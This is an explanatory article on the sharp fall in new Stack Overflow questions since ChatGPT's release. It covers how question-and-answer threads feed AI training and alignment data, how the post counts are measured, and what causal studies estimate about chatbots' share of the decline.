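# The decline of human question-and-answer sites and the supply of human data for AI alignment

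## What do question-and-answer sites record that AI training can use?

A question-and-answer site is a public website where people post questions, others answer, comment and vote, and the thread stays online. The best known among programmers is Stack Overflow, which Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky opened in 2008. It belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of such sites that also covers mathematics and many other subjects. For more than a decade, programmers who searched the web for an error message very often found a Stack Overflow page where somebody had already had the same problem. AI developers trained their models on those pages. People now take many of the same questions to chatbots. Stack Overflow received 1,442 new questions in July 2026, down from 207,204 in March 2014, according to figures the news site PPC Land (2026) took from Stack Exchange's public database.

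Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people intend and would endorse. Developers need some record of what people consider a good answer and how they object to a bad one. Stack Overflow accumulated such a record as a by-product of people trying to get their programs to run.

### One question, from post to edit

An invented case is the easiest way to see what such a record contains. In January 2016 a programmer in Berlin has a small program, written in the language Python, that notes the time of every incoming order. It runs on a laptop and on a rented server, and the two logs disagree by an hour. The programmer posts a description of the problem together with the code, and adds tags naming the topics. (Stack Overflow demands at least one tag and allows five, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*.)

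The first answerer replies ten minutes later that the program calls `datetime.now()`, which reads the local clock, and that the server's clock runs on universal time, an hour behind Berlin in winter. The answerer recommends `datetime.utcnow()` instead, without further explanation. An hour later, a second person recommends `datetime.now(timezone.utc)` because `utcnow()` returns a time with no time zone attached, so any code that uses the value later has to assume one.

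By then the asker has tried the first answer, seen that the two logs agree, and marked it as accepted. A third person comments under it that if the program ever converts that bare reading into a timestamp (a count of seconds since 1970), Python will assume local time, and the Berlin laptop will be an hour out again. Over the following years, readers who find the page vote on both answers, leaving the accepted one with a score of 14 and the other with 41. In October 2023, Python's developers release a new version that officially discourages the use of `utcnow()`, and a passing user edits the accepted answer to add a warning and the newer call.

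*An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (Wiratsin, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer about testing web software that the asker accepted in November 2016. An edit in December 2018 moved one setup step so that programmers no longer had to repeat it in every test. When the researchers first searched for projects containing similar code, seven of the ten they found still had the older version.

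### Explanation, disagreement and judgment

The second answerer explains why a bare clock reading causes trouble. The asker's post is also an explanation in a way, because it shows what a competent person failed to understand. The two answers disagree with each other, and the comment disagrees with the first answer. The votes and the acceptance are judgments. The edit is partly a judgment too, since somebody decided that the old text was no longer good enough, and it leaves a before-and-after pair in the answer's history.

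Alignment-relevant human data here means human explanations, disagreements and judgments that can train or test how a model behaves. The boundary is not sharp. A bare line of working code mostly helps a model write Python. The comment is useful for alignment because it documents an answer that satisfied the person who asked but was still going to mislead them.

Acceptance and votes favor different answers in the Berlin thread. Only the asker can accept an answer, and can accept at most one. Microsoft's *Accept answer*, a help page for the company's own question-and-answer site, says that an accepted answer is "not always the best or final answer" and only means that it solved the asker's problem. A score adds up the votes of everyone who chose to vote. Stack Overflow's *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010) says voting is meant to move good content to the top and wrong content to the bottom, and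 to decide who gains the reputation needed to help run the site. Votes don't include reasons, so the scores of 41 and 14 don't show whether readers cared about the time-zone trap or simply liked the longer explanation. A score also depends on how many people saw the post.

At its height, the site produced all of this in large quantities. Stack Overflow's *Year in Review 2015* (2016) counts 2.5 million questions, 3.2 million answers, 16 million upvotes, 2.3 million downvotes, nearly 10 million comments and 3.4 million edits. That is roughly three votes for each new post, and some of those votes will have gone to older posts, so the votes provide little evidence about a typical answer.

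Disagreement is also scarcer than the Berlin thread suggests. *Essential Sentences for Navigating Stack Overflow Answers* (2019) reports that 37% of questions had more than one answer, so nearly two thirds had no rival answers to compare. Comments supply some of the missing disagreement. *Recommending Insightful Comments for Source Code using Crowdsourced Knowledge* (2018) describes 706 comments sorted by hand, some of which pointed out bugs, errors and limitations in posted code, while many were simple thank-yous. But comments are the least durable part of a thread. According to *How do comments work?*, a guide on Stack Exchange's discussion site, they have no public revision history, and authors or moderators can delete them without warning.

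How often does a correction make it from the comment into the answer? The published figures look contradictory until one checks what each of them counts:

- *Towards Better Answers* (2024) cites an earlier finding that users edited only 4.6% of answers after any comment. That includes comments which asked for nothing.
- Zhang and colleagues looked at answers that a commenter had called outdated, and found that users ever updated 20.5% of them.
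- Wiratsin and colleagues cite a study of comments that asked for a specific fix. Answerers dealt with 55.3% of those within a day, and 36.5% were still open after a year.

Even by the most favorable estimate, more than a third of explicit requests go unmet for a year, so a developer who collects the answers but discards the comments will collect many mistakes without their corrections. Zhang and colleagues traced most outdated answers to changes in a language or library, as in the last step of the Berlin story. They also found that commenters flagged 58.4% of the outdated answers within 24 hours of posting, which suggests that more than half were already out of date when they were posted.

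### Where a model can use the material

Developers build a chatbot's underlying model in stages, and they can use a thread in several of them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. The Berlin thread is ordinary text at this stage, and its votes and acceptance mark affect training only if the developer uses them to decide which pages to keep or leaves them in the text.

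A pretrained model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009. Developers next train such a model on questions paired with good answers to teach it to reply, and question-and-answer threads are already in this format.

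The following step uses comparisons. Someone looks at two answers to the same question and picks one, and after many thousands of such choices the developer trains a preference model (engineers more often say "reward model"), which reads an answer and returns a number. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the numbers into a prediction about people. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

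P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that they give high probabilities to the choices people made. Only the differences between scores matter, so a high score means that people are likely to prefer an answer to its alternatives, not that it is true. Lambert makes the same point about the underlying data, in which the chosen answer is often better than the alternatives but not correct.

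The Berlin thread would supply one such comparison, but the second answer got more votes while the asker accepted the first. The data don't determine which answer to mark as preferred, so a developer has to decide whether the model should learn to predict the voters' judgment or the asker's.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback then uses the preference model to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the step, training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. No person needs to read these answers during training, because human judgment enters through the earlier comparisons. Faults in that judgment carry over too. If voters tended to favor long answers, the preference model will give long answers higher scores, and the language model will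 learn to be long-winded.

Old votes have limited practical use at this stage. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the compared answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, but Stack Overflow's voters compared answers that people wrote.

Developers can train AI on some tasks without human preferences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the use of verifiable rewards, which are training signals from automatic checks such as passed software tests, for mathematics and code, where correctness matters most. A test that ran the first answer on a machine set to Berlin time and then requested a timestamp would expose the fault without any votes. But someone has to think of running that test, and in the story the commenter did. The test also would not show whether the explanation made sense to the person who asked.

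Finally, human answers can be used for evaluation, which means testing a model. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions with the human answers. More than half of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information, and 78% were inconsistent in some way with the human ones. Those results are no guide to current models, but the same method still works as long as the questions are new to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the test questions, among the reasons test scores can mislead. A question posted last week therefore makes a better test than a famous thread from 2016.

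### The same question put to a chatbot

Suppose the Berlin programmer has the problem in 2026 and pastes the code into a chatbot. The chatbot replies in seconds, quite possibly with the newer call and a clear explanation of time zones. This reply may well be more helpful than either of the 2016 answers.

A private conversation with an AI assistant is a much poorer record than a public question-and-answer thread. Only the assistant answers, so if its reply contains a timestamp mistake, only the person who asked can object. That person is badly placed to notice the mistake, because it shows up only later and only on some machines. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) observe in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* that a community does not scrutinise such exchanges and no searchable archive preserves them. The next programmer with the same problem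 therefore cannot look up the earlier exchange.

The exchange does leave a chat log, which is held privately by the company that runs the chatbot. del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, stress that OpenAI owns people's conversations with ChatGPT, so only OpenAI can train on them. These logs contain some judgments, since a user may write back that the hour is still wrong, press a thumbs-down button, or choose between two replies shown side by side. But outsiders cannot see the logs, and no third party takes part in the conversations. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, worry that openly shared knowledge will run short as "closed chatbot services" meet more of people's needs. They add that AI developers should worry too, because they rely heavily on that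 knowledge.

When a thread is public, a stranger who knows better may come across it and write down what they know. But most Stack Overflow questions never drew a second answer, and many corrections in the comments were ignored.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Reports of a site's decline may refer to its visits, new questions, new answers or archive size, which can change independently.

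| Quantity | A measured value | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | over 100 million visitors a month | all 174 Stack Exchange sites, March 2019 |
| New questions | 1,806,827 | Stack Overflow, two years from 30 November 2021 |
| New answers | 2,479,528 | Stack Overflow, same two years |
| Archive | about 24 million questions and 36 million answers | Stack Overflow, August 2026 |

The first figure comes from Joel Spolsky's *The next CEO of Stack Overflow*, which also reports that about 125,000 people a month were writing answers. Willison (2019), in *28th March 2019*, calculated that this was 0.125% of visitors, or one in 800. Because so few visitors write, a site could lose a large share of its readers and hardly any of its answers, or the reverse. The two middle rows are counts by Kim and colleagues. The archive figure is from PPC Land, which also cautions that a count of new questions doesn't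 measure reading, answering or editing.

The archive is accumulated data, while new questions, new answers and visits measure continuing activity. Developers can keep using the archive after people stop asking questions, but it will contain nothing about software released after that. New questions introduce unfamiliar problems, and new answers provide explanations and alternatives to compare. Visits contribute indirectly, when readers vote or correct something. Many researchers count "posts", meaning questions and answers together, so a percentage fall in posts need not match the percentage fall in questions.

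The number of questions recorded for a year depends on when someone counts them, because the public database omits deleted posts, and users and moderators keep deleting old ones. Stack Overflow announced 2.5 million questions for 2015, but when PPC Land checked the database in 2026, the highest total for any year was 2,183,926, for 2016.

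## How far have posting and traffic fallen?

Stack Overflow users posted 969 new questions in September 2026. In March 2014, the site's busiest month, they posted that many about every three and a half hours. For *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, Cornelißen (2026) read the monthly counts from Stack Exchange's public database at the end of October. All figures in the table are taken from that one reading so that the rows are comparable.

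| Month | New questions | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,169 | 100% |
| November 2022 | 109,120 | 53% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | 8.6% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | 2.0% |
| September 2026 | 969 | 0.5% |
| October 2026, to the 24th | 808 | incomplete month |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the second row is effectively the last month before its release. At the same pace, all of October would total a little over 1,000 questions, about the same as August's 1,019. The decline may be leveling off, but three months is very little evidence.

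### Before ChatGPT and after

The site passed a million questions a year in 2011 and stayed above two million from 2013 to 2017, according to PPC Land. In 2022 it received 1,336,266 questions, 39% fewer than the 2016 record of 2,183,926. In 2025 it received 108,981, which was 92% fewer than in 2022.

The number of questions asked each year fell by about 8% a year from 2016 to 2022 and by about 57% a year from 2022 to 2025. The absolute losses are closer, with about 848,000 fewer questions in 2022 than in 2016 and about 1,227,000 fewer in 2025 than in 2022. Two fifths of the total loss came before ChatGPT's first full year, so the absolute numbers make chatbots look less responsible than the percentages do. The percentages are the better guide for a developer looking for new threads, because the 92% fall from 2022 to 2025 left very little to collect.

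The total rose back to 1,855,259 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Three fifths of the pre-ChatGPT decline happened over the next two years, so the decline was already speeding up when ChatGPT appeared. It then sped up much more, with drops of 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. In the first seven months of 2026, users posted 12,322 questions, about as many as in two days of 2016.

People date the start of the decline differently. The peak month was in 2014, and the peak year was 2016. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, an essay by a former contributor who counted all 216 months to July 2026, dates the sustained decline from March 2018, when questions were down 14.2% from a year earlier. All these dates are well before ChatGPT's release. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg warns against attributing the whole decline after 2022 to AI, because moderators also went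 on strike in 2023 and the site's policy on AI content changed.

### How the count works

Most published figures come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a web page where anyone can run queries on a copy of the network's database. The query behind the best-known chart counts the questions created each month. The figures in the contributor's essay and those from Poleg come from Stack Exchange's official programming interface, which returns the number of questions posted between any two dates. The two sources agree closely for old months. For March 2014, PPC Land found 207,204 questions using the Data Explorer, and the essay's count through the interface was 207,189.

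Both routes leave out deleted questions, so the count for a given month falls as its questions are deleted. Even the count for March 2014 fell by 35 between PPC Land's reading in August 2026 and Cornelißen's in October. Counts for recent months fall much faster. In the first half of August, PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026. The interface gave 1,346. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, gave 1,304 in the middle of August. By late October Cornelißen found 1,175, nearly a fifth fewer than PPC Land had reported less than three months earlier.

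Since old months have had longer to lose questions, the deletions make the long decline look slightly smaller than it was.

An unfinished month can also be mistaken for a crash. On Stack Overflow's discussion site, TylerH (2026) divided the last data point, 1,447 questions, by 31 to get a daily rate. That count most likely covered only part of January 2026. ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) later gave 2,640 for that month, and PPC Land's August reading was 2,910.

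The last pair of readings is odd because deletion can only lower a month's count once the month is over, yet the count for January went up. Counts for other months also rose. The next table compares the readings. The early ones come from ITPro and Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*, the August ones from PPC Land, and the October ones from Cornelißen.

| Month counted | Early 2026 | August 2026 | Late October 2026 |
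|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,862 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| January 2026 | 2,640 | 2,910 | – |
| June 2026 | – | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | – | 1,442 | 1,175 |

The question count for December 2025 had fallen by about 550 by August, as one would expect, but it then rose by about 850 between August and October. The count for June 2026 rose by more than half from its August level.

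One possible cause is that the public copy of the database lacked some questions for a time. In autumn 2025 Stack Overflow was testing open-ended questions that ask for advice, tools or best practices. It said it would mix these into the ordinary question feeds, and by March 2026 it had opened the format to all users (Stack Overflow, 2026). But in November 2025 a user reported that these questions were missing from the Data Explorer (Mad Scientist, *opinion based questions are missing from sede*). A staff member replied that such posts count like any other question, then apologized for wrongly believing that the table listing them was public, and promised to release it. Another user asked whether the fix would also add the missing posts.

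If the company did add them between August and October 2026, the counts would have risen only for months since the trial began. The count for December 2024 kept shrinking, which fits, but the count for July 2026 fell by 267 questions when it should have risen as June's did. Nobody appears to have confirmed this explanation or offered a better one.

The highest figures probably include deleted posts, which the Data Explorer has in one of its tables. One count that circulated in December 2025 showed 5,346 questions for August 2008, while the ordinary query gives 3,744, so it presumably used that table. Deleted posts would also explain the highest figure in circulation for December 2025, which is 6,866.

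None of this matters much for the size of the long fall, since the drop from the peak would still be 99% if the September figure were doubled. It does matter a lot for claims about a single month. PPC Land reported in August that questions rose 34% from June to July, while in Cornelißen's reading they fell 31% between the same months. Anyone who needs a settled number for 2025 can count from Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), a fixed copy of the network's posts through the end of that year.

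### Visits

Most of Stack Overflow's readers stayed during ChatGPT's first year. In August 2023, Stack Overflow (2023) reported that traffic was about 5% lower than a year earlier. The drop had been larger in April, at about 14%, which the company attributed to programmers trying the newly released GPT-4. Users asked 41% fewer questions in 2023 than in 2022, a decline about eight times as large as the 5% drop in traffic.

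The company published those numbers to correct a chart that seemed to show a loss of 35% or even 50%. In May 2022 it had reclassified the tracking cookie for Google Analytics, the service that counted its visitors, and the service recorded fewer visitors from then on. That September the company moved to a newer version of the service with stronger privacy settings. The old data stayed on a page open only to users with more than 25,000 reputation points, and the chart spread from there across social media.

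A contributor objected in a comment under the company's post that nobody needs Google Analytics to count questions, answers and votes. By the site's own statistics, the contributor wrote, questions and answers were down more than 70% from their peak in May 2020. The two can both be right, since the company was talking about how much people read the site and the contributor about how much they write on it. They disagreed about which of these shows whether the site is healthy. The amount of writing is the better measure for anyone who wants new explanations and corrections to train or test a model on.

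Stack Overflow's yearly survey of programmers provides more recent evidence on reading. In 2025, 82% of respondents visited the site at least several times a month, and 35% visited after having trouble with an AI answer (Stack Overflow, 2025). According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% now visit less often for simple questions. Another 16% visit more often to check where an AI answer came from, a smaller share than the year before. When asked where they look for answers, 83% said they search online and 70% said they ask an AI agent.

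The 64% is hard to convert into a number of visits because it counts small and large drops alike. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer, told ITPro that he opened Stack Overflow ten times a day before AI but had not visited for at least a month by the time of the interview. Someone who went from ten visits a day to nine would count the same. The true share may be higher than 64%, since people who fill in a Stack Overflow survey are probably fonder of the site than most programmers. Participation in the survey has also fallen, from more than 49,000 responses in 2025 (PPC Land) to 30,903 in 2026 (Stack Overflow, 2026).

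### The company's reply

On 28 October 2026, news that Stack Overflow was getting fewer than 1,000 questions a month drew around 700 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The company responded the next day with a post called "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". In the passage reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's senior vice president of community says the headlines mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for a loss of knowledge.

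The vice president mainly argues that AI developers use the site's content to train models and to supply assistants with facts. A programmer may therefore rely on a Stack Overflow answer without opening the site. The vice president also cites the survey's 64%, and adds that developers report asking more advanced questions and coming to the site to verify what an AI told them. The rest of the reply is about two other products: Stack Internal, which collects and organizes knowledge inside companies, and Stack Overflow for Agents, an exchange still in testing where AI agents share and check solutions.

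Prashanth Chandrasekar, the chief executive, had made a similar case to ITPro earlier in the year, saying that very few of the people sharing the chart know the reality of the business, whose Stack Internal product is used at more than 25,000 organizations.

Even if all of that is true, the supply of new public threads is still down by 99%, and the vice president does not dispute that count. A company can do well for years from its archive and business products while almost nobody adds to the archive. Employees who explain something in Stack Internal are writing for their employer, and the knowledge exchanged on Stack Overflow for Agents comes from software. Neither gives outsiders a new record of people explaining things to each other and disagreeing. The company's point about more advanced questions is stronger, since a few hard questions may be worth more than many easy ones, but the reply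 supports it only with what developers say about themselves.

TylerH defends the low numbers because volunteers have to answer new questions, close the bad ones and tidy up the rest. In TylerH's view, the remaining volunteers could manage a few thousand questions a month, or 10,000 at most, and a return to 100,000 or 200,000 would be nearly as big a problem as having too few. That seems a fair point about 2014, when the site received more than 6,000 questions a day. But TylerH also thought that even 1,447 a month was a bit too low for a healthy site, and the count has since fallen below that, so the argument is less reassuring about 2026.

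### Other sites

Stack Overflow's decline stands out partly because the public can count every post by month. Few other sites allow this, so anyone comparing them has to rely on visits, revenue or what the owners choose to announce.

Wikipedia has lost readers much more slowly. In May 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, improved the way it detects automated visitors. It then found that visits by people had fallen by about 8% in a year, according to Huxiu. Total visits rose over the same period, PPC Land reports, because visits by crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically, often for AI companies) increased by more than human visits fell. Without the better detection, Wikipedia would have appeared to be growing. Huxiu describes this as a loss of readers and not of contributions. Marshall Miller, a senior director of product at the foundation, expects contributions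 to fall too, since fewer visitors means fewer people who become editors. The 8% is best compared with the 5% fall that Stack Overflow reported for its own traffic in 2023, and doesn't show whether Wikipedia will lose writers as Stack Overflow has.

The other Stack Exchange sites would make the best comparison, because they share Stack Overflow's software and voting system and differ mainly in subject. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with mathematics sites and with Chinese and Russian programming sites in the first months after ChatGPT's release. Posting held up better on all of those sites than on Stack Overflow. But chatbots were poor at mathematics then, and access to ChatGPT was limited in China and Russia. Models have since become far better at mathematics, and programmers in China now have capable domestic models, so the 2023 result is no reason to assume that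 posting on these sites is still holding up.

SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange communities by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University. After ChatGPT came out, the share of new users still taking part a year later fell by nearly half on the sites where AI gives the best answers, while the group of committed regulars stayed about the same. Because regulars write many of the answers, such a site can keep up its number of answers for some time, then run short when regulars leave and nobody has replaced them.

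For Reddit, a very large network of discussion boards, the evidence is mostly financial. PPC Land mentions a quarter in which Reddit earned $549 million from advertising and $36 million from licensing its data. A site that had lost 99% of its activity would struggle to sell that much advertising, so a collapse on Stack Overflow's scale looks very unlikely, but Reddit could easily have earned this much during a slower decline. Some of the posts may also not be human, as Huxiu quotes the developer Pieter Levels complaining that promotional bots have taken over Reddit.

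In January 2024 Quora, a general question-and-answer site, raised $75 million to expand Poe, a competing service that lets people talk to many different AI models. The funding shows where Quora's managers expected growth, but not how many people still write answers on Quora.

Chegg, which sold students answers to homework questions, comes closest to Stack Overflow in the scale of its losses. By May 2026 its market value had fallen about 99% from its peak, according to Huxiu, and it had laid off 22% of its staff and then 45% of those remaining within one year. But share prices reflect what investors expect. Chegg's answers were also behind a subscription, so their loss removes little from the public record.

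Some of the conversation has moved to other public places. Schmalbach told ITPro that web searches now lead more often to GitHub Issues, where software maintainers and users publicly discuss faults in the software. A question that moves there from Stack Overflow still gets a public answer, often from the person who wrote the code, but it reduces Stack Overflow's count just as a question typed into a chatbot does.

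## How much of the fall did chatbots cause?

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow fell slowly for most of a decade, then very fast after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The timing points to chatbots as a cause of the faster decline, but the other explanations people gave for the decline before ChatGPT still apply.

One explanation is that strict moderation and rude replies drove people away, especially newcomers. Another is that users had answered most common problems in the site's first ten years, and a programmer who finds the old thread has no reason to ask again. A third is that people took their questions elsewhere, to chat groups on services such as Discord, to the discussion pages of software projects on GitHub, or to video tutorials.

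All of these causes work gradually, which fits the slow decline from 2014 to 2022, but it is hard to see why any of them would suddenly become several times stronger. Researchers measuring the effect of chatbots have therefore looked for a break in the trend around ChatGPT's release, and have compared Stack Overflow with cases where they would not expect a break.

### Stack Overflow against four other sites

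The best-known estimate comes from *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs. They counted posts (questions and answers) on Stack Overflow from January 2022 to May 2023. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to about 40,000. At the earlier pace of decline, that drop would have taken almost three years.

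They then made the same count for four similar sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less:

- Mathematics and MathOverflow are question-and-answer sites for university-level and research-level mathematics. The free version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics at the time and scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams.
- The Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault cover programming, but OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, so people there had to get around a block to use it.

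The method, difference-in-differences, takes the change on Stack Overflow after the release and subtracts the change on the other sites over the same weeks. The researchers did this with a regression:

log(posts on site p in week t) = α(p) + λ(t) + β × Treated(p, t) + error

The term α(p) is a constant for each site, which accounts for Stack Overflow being much larger than MathOverflow. The term λ(t) is a constant for each week, which accounts for anything that affects all five sites at once, such as Christmas. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of ChatGPT's release onward, and 0 everywhere else. The coefficient β measures how far Stack Overflow diverged from the other sites after the release.

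The estimate of β is −0.163. Because the regression uses logarithms, the proportion of posts remaining is e^(−0.163), or 0.85. Stack Overflow therefore had 85% of the posts it would otherwise have had, a fall of 15%. In their 2023 preprint, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used a slightly different regression and a longer period, and found a coefficient of −0.17. This converts to a fall of 1 − e^(−0.17) = 0.156, or 15.6%. Reading the coefficient directly as 17% slightly overstates the fall, and the error grows with the size of the effect. For example, a fall of 25% corresponds to a coefficient of about −0.29.

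The 15% is an average over the six months. When the researchers estimated a separate effect for every week, they found little at first, then a steady decline starting about eight weeks after the release. The gap leveled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023.

These figures are imprecise. The standard error on the average implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 24%. For questions alone, the estimated fall is only 10% and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. So the evidence is weaker for questions, the measure plotted in the famous chart of Stack Overflow's decline, than for questions and answers combined.

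### Can the comparison be trusted?

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that Stack Overflow would have moved in step with the other four sites if ChatGPT had never appeared. Nobody can observe that, so Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked whether the sites moved together before the release, by plotting all five and estimating week-by-week gaps for the preceding months. They also reran the regression with a separate trend for each site, and again with data going back to 2019. The result held each time. They started the main analysis in 2022 to keep the pandemic surge, and the return to normal after it, out of the baseline.

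They call 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. Suppose it reduced posts by 30% on Stack Overflow and 5% on the others. For every 100 posts that would otherwise have appeared, Stack Overflow would have 70 and the others 95. Since 70/95 is 0.74, the comparison would show a fall of 26%, less than the true 30%. Answers pasted from ChatGPT would also hide part of the fall because they count as posts, although Stack Overflow banned them within a week of ChatGPT's release.

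This argument only covers errors that make the estimate too low. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) object in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* that the estimate would also include the effect of anything else that reduced activity on Stack Overflow that winter but not on the other four sites. A hiring slump among American programmers, for instance, would look like an effect of ChatGPT. So 25% is a lower bound only if nothing of the kind happened.

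The results for individual programming languages make a coincidence less likely. Because the other sites use different tags, the researchers fitted a trend to each language's own weekly posts and measured how much its slope changed after ChatGPT's release. The slope fell for most of the 69 languages, with Python and JavaScript among the largest drops. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for computing on graphics chips, rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Languages used in more GitHub projects tended to have larger drops, with a correlation of −0.45. ChatGPT was trained partly on GitHub, so its training data presumably included far more code in those languages, which helped it answer questions about them. How well a language's programmers were paid made no clear difference.

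Moderators are unlikely to have suddenly become stricter about Python in particular. A more plausible alternative is that many questions had already been answered, since the popular languages also have the most old answers, but this doesn't explain why the trend changed when it did. The researchers' measure may somewhat exaggerate how much more the popular languages lost. They expressed each language's change in standard deviations of its own weekly count, and small languages have noisy counts, so an equal percentage fall looks smaller for them. In a second regression, which compared more and less popular languages directly, the popular ones also lost more.

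Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of 89,184 developers also provides some evidence about individuals. Those who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than otherwise similar developers who did not, which is very small next to a 25% fall. But the survey reached people mainly through Stack Overflow, so anyone who had already left for ChatGPT was unlikely to fill it in.

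### Stack Overflow against its own past

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, studied October 2021 to March 2023 and made two comparisons. For visits, they took the 1,000 most popular websites and built a weighted mix whose traffic had closely followed Stack Overflow's before ChatGPT launched. They used it to predict how many visitors Stack Overflow would have had after the launch without ChatGPT. The actual number was about a million a day, or 12%, lower than predicted.

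To measure the effect on questions, Burtch and colleagues compared Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics in the winter of ChatGPT's release with the previous winter. If questions on a topic normally drop by some percentage between October and March, only a larger drop counts as an effect. They found a marked fall, but accounts of its size vary. In a column for Communications of the ACM, they put it at more than 10% per topic. In slides for a talk, they gave about 15%, or roughly 150 fewer questions per topic each week. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite the same research as finding a fall in posts of roughly 20%. Xue and colleagues' estimates varied even more. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, they reported a 2.6% fall on Stack Overflow in 2023 and an average fall of 14% in the 2026 version of the same study.

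Burtch and colleagues' comparison with the previous year seems to control for a steady decline, although Ibrahim and Zaki object that such comparisons do not control for long-running trends. If Stack Overflow had been losing 1% of its questions a month in both winters, the loss would cancel out. But if the decline was speeding up for unrelated reasons, say from 1% a month to 2%, the estimate would wrongly include the extra 1% as an effect of ChatGPT. Stack Overflow's decline was speeding up before the release, so some of the estimated effect may come from a trend that began before ChatGPT.

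### Why did Reddit hold up?

Burtch and colleagues then repeated the analysis for Reddit communities on the same programming topics, as a parallel case and not as the control group for Stack Overflow. They detected no decline in posting on Reddit. They also found no clear rise, which counts against the idea that Stack Overflow's users simply moved to Reddit.

The researchers attribute the difference between the sites to what they call "social fabric". They argue that people go to Stack Overflow purely for information but go to Reddit partly for each other's company, for which a chatbot is a poor substitute. They cite earlier research that describes Reddit's developer communities as more sociable. But they did not measure social ties and compare communities with more or fewer of them. Reddit and Stack Overflow also have different rules, and Reddit posts can be news links or jokes, so the total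 number of posts could hide a fall in requests for help.

The study by Ibrahim and Zaki is a better test of whether companionship protected Reddit. They compared 26 communities where people mostly want facts or procedures, such as those for legal advice and technical support, with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants. If companionship protected Reddit, the advice communities should have lost posts, because someone asking about a lease usually just wants an answer. Instead, their posts rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities in the first six months, and the 95% range excludes a fall of more than 3.4%.

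The number of posts could have held steady even as people left, if AI-written posts replaced theirs. To check, Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 posts through a program that scores how machine-like a text is. In a later period, 2024 and 2025, the share of AI-written posts had risen only two or three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. They calculate that a difference of about five points would be needed to hide even the smallest decline that earlier researchers had reported for Reddit.

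This leaves the social explanation looking weak. Something did protect Reddit, at least in those first months, but sociability doesn't seem to be it.

Ibrahim and Zaki also tested the method itself by repeating their analysis at 66 earlier dates when nothing had been released. They found that ChatGPT had made no detectable difference to communities for idle curiosity, such as "Explain Like I'm Five". These communities lost 18% of their posts relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT appeared, with a p-value of 0.002, but they had been losing about 18% a year at the earlier dates too. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that ordinary drift between communities could have produced any of the published estimates.

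The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion for Stack Overflow. The drift they measured was between groups of Reddit communities over a full year, whereas Stack Overflow's gap opened within a few months, after a period in which the five sites had moved together. Still, repeating the four-site comparison at dozens of earlier dates would be an easy and useful check.

| Study | What it compares | Last month covered | Estimated change |
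|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow posts with four similar sites | May 2023 | down 15% on average, 25% by the end |
| Burtch and colleagues | Stack Overflow visits with a mix of other websites | March 2023 | down 12% |
| Burtch and colleagues | Stack Overflow questions with the previous winter | March 2023 | down by between 10% and 15%, by their own accounts |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | Reddit advice posts with hobby communities | May 2023 | up 5%, not clearly different from zero |

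Every estimate in the table covers six months or less after ChatGPT's release, when relatively few people used it and the model was much worse than today's.

### The older decline

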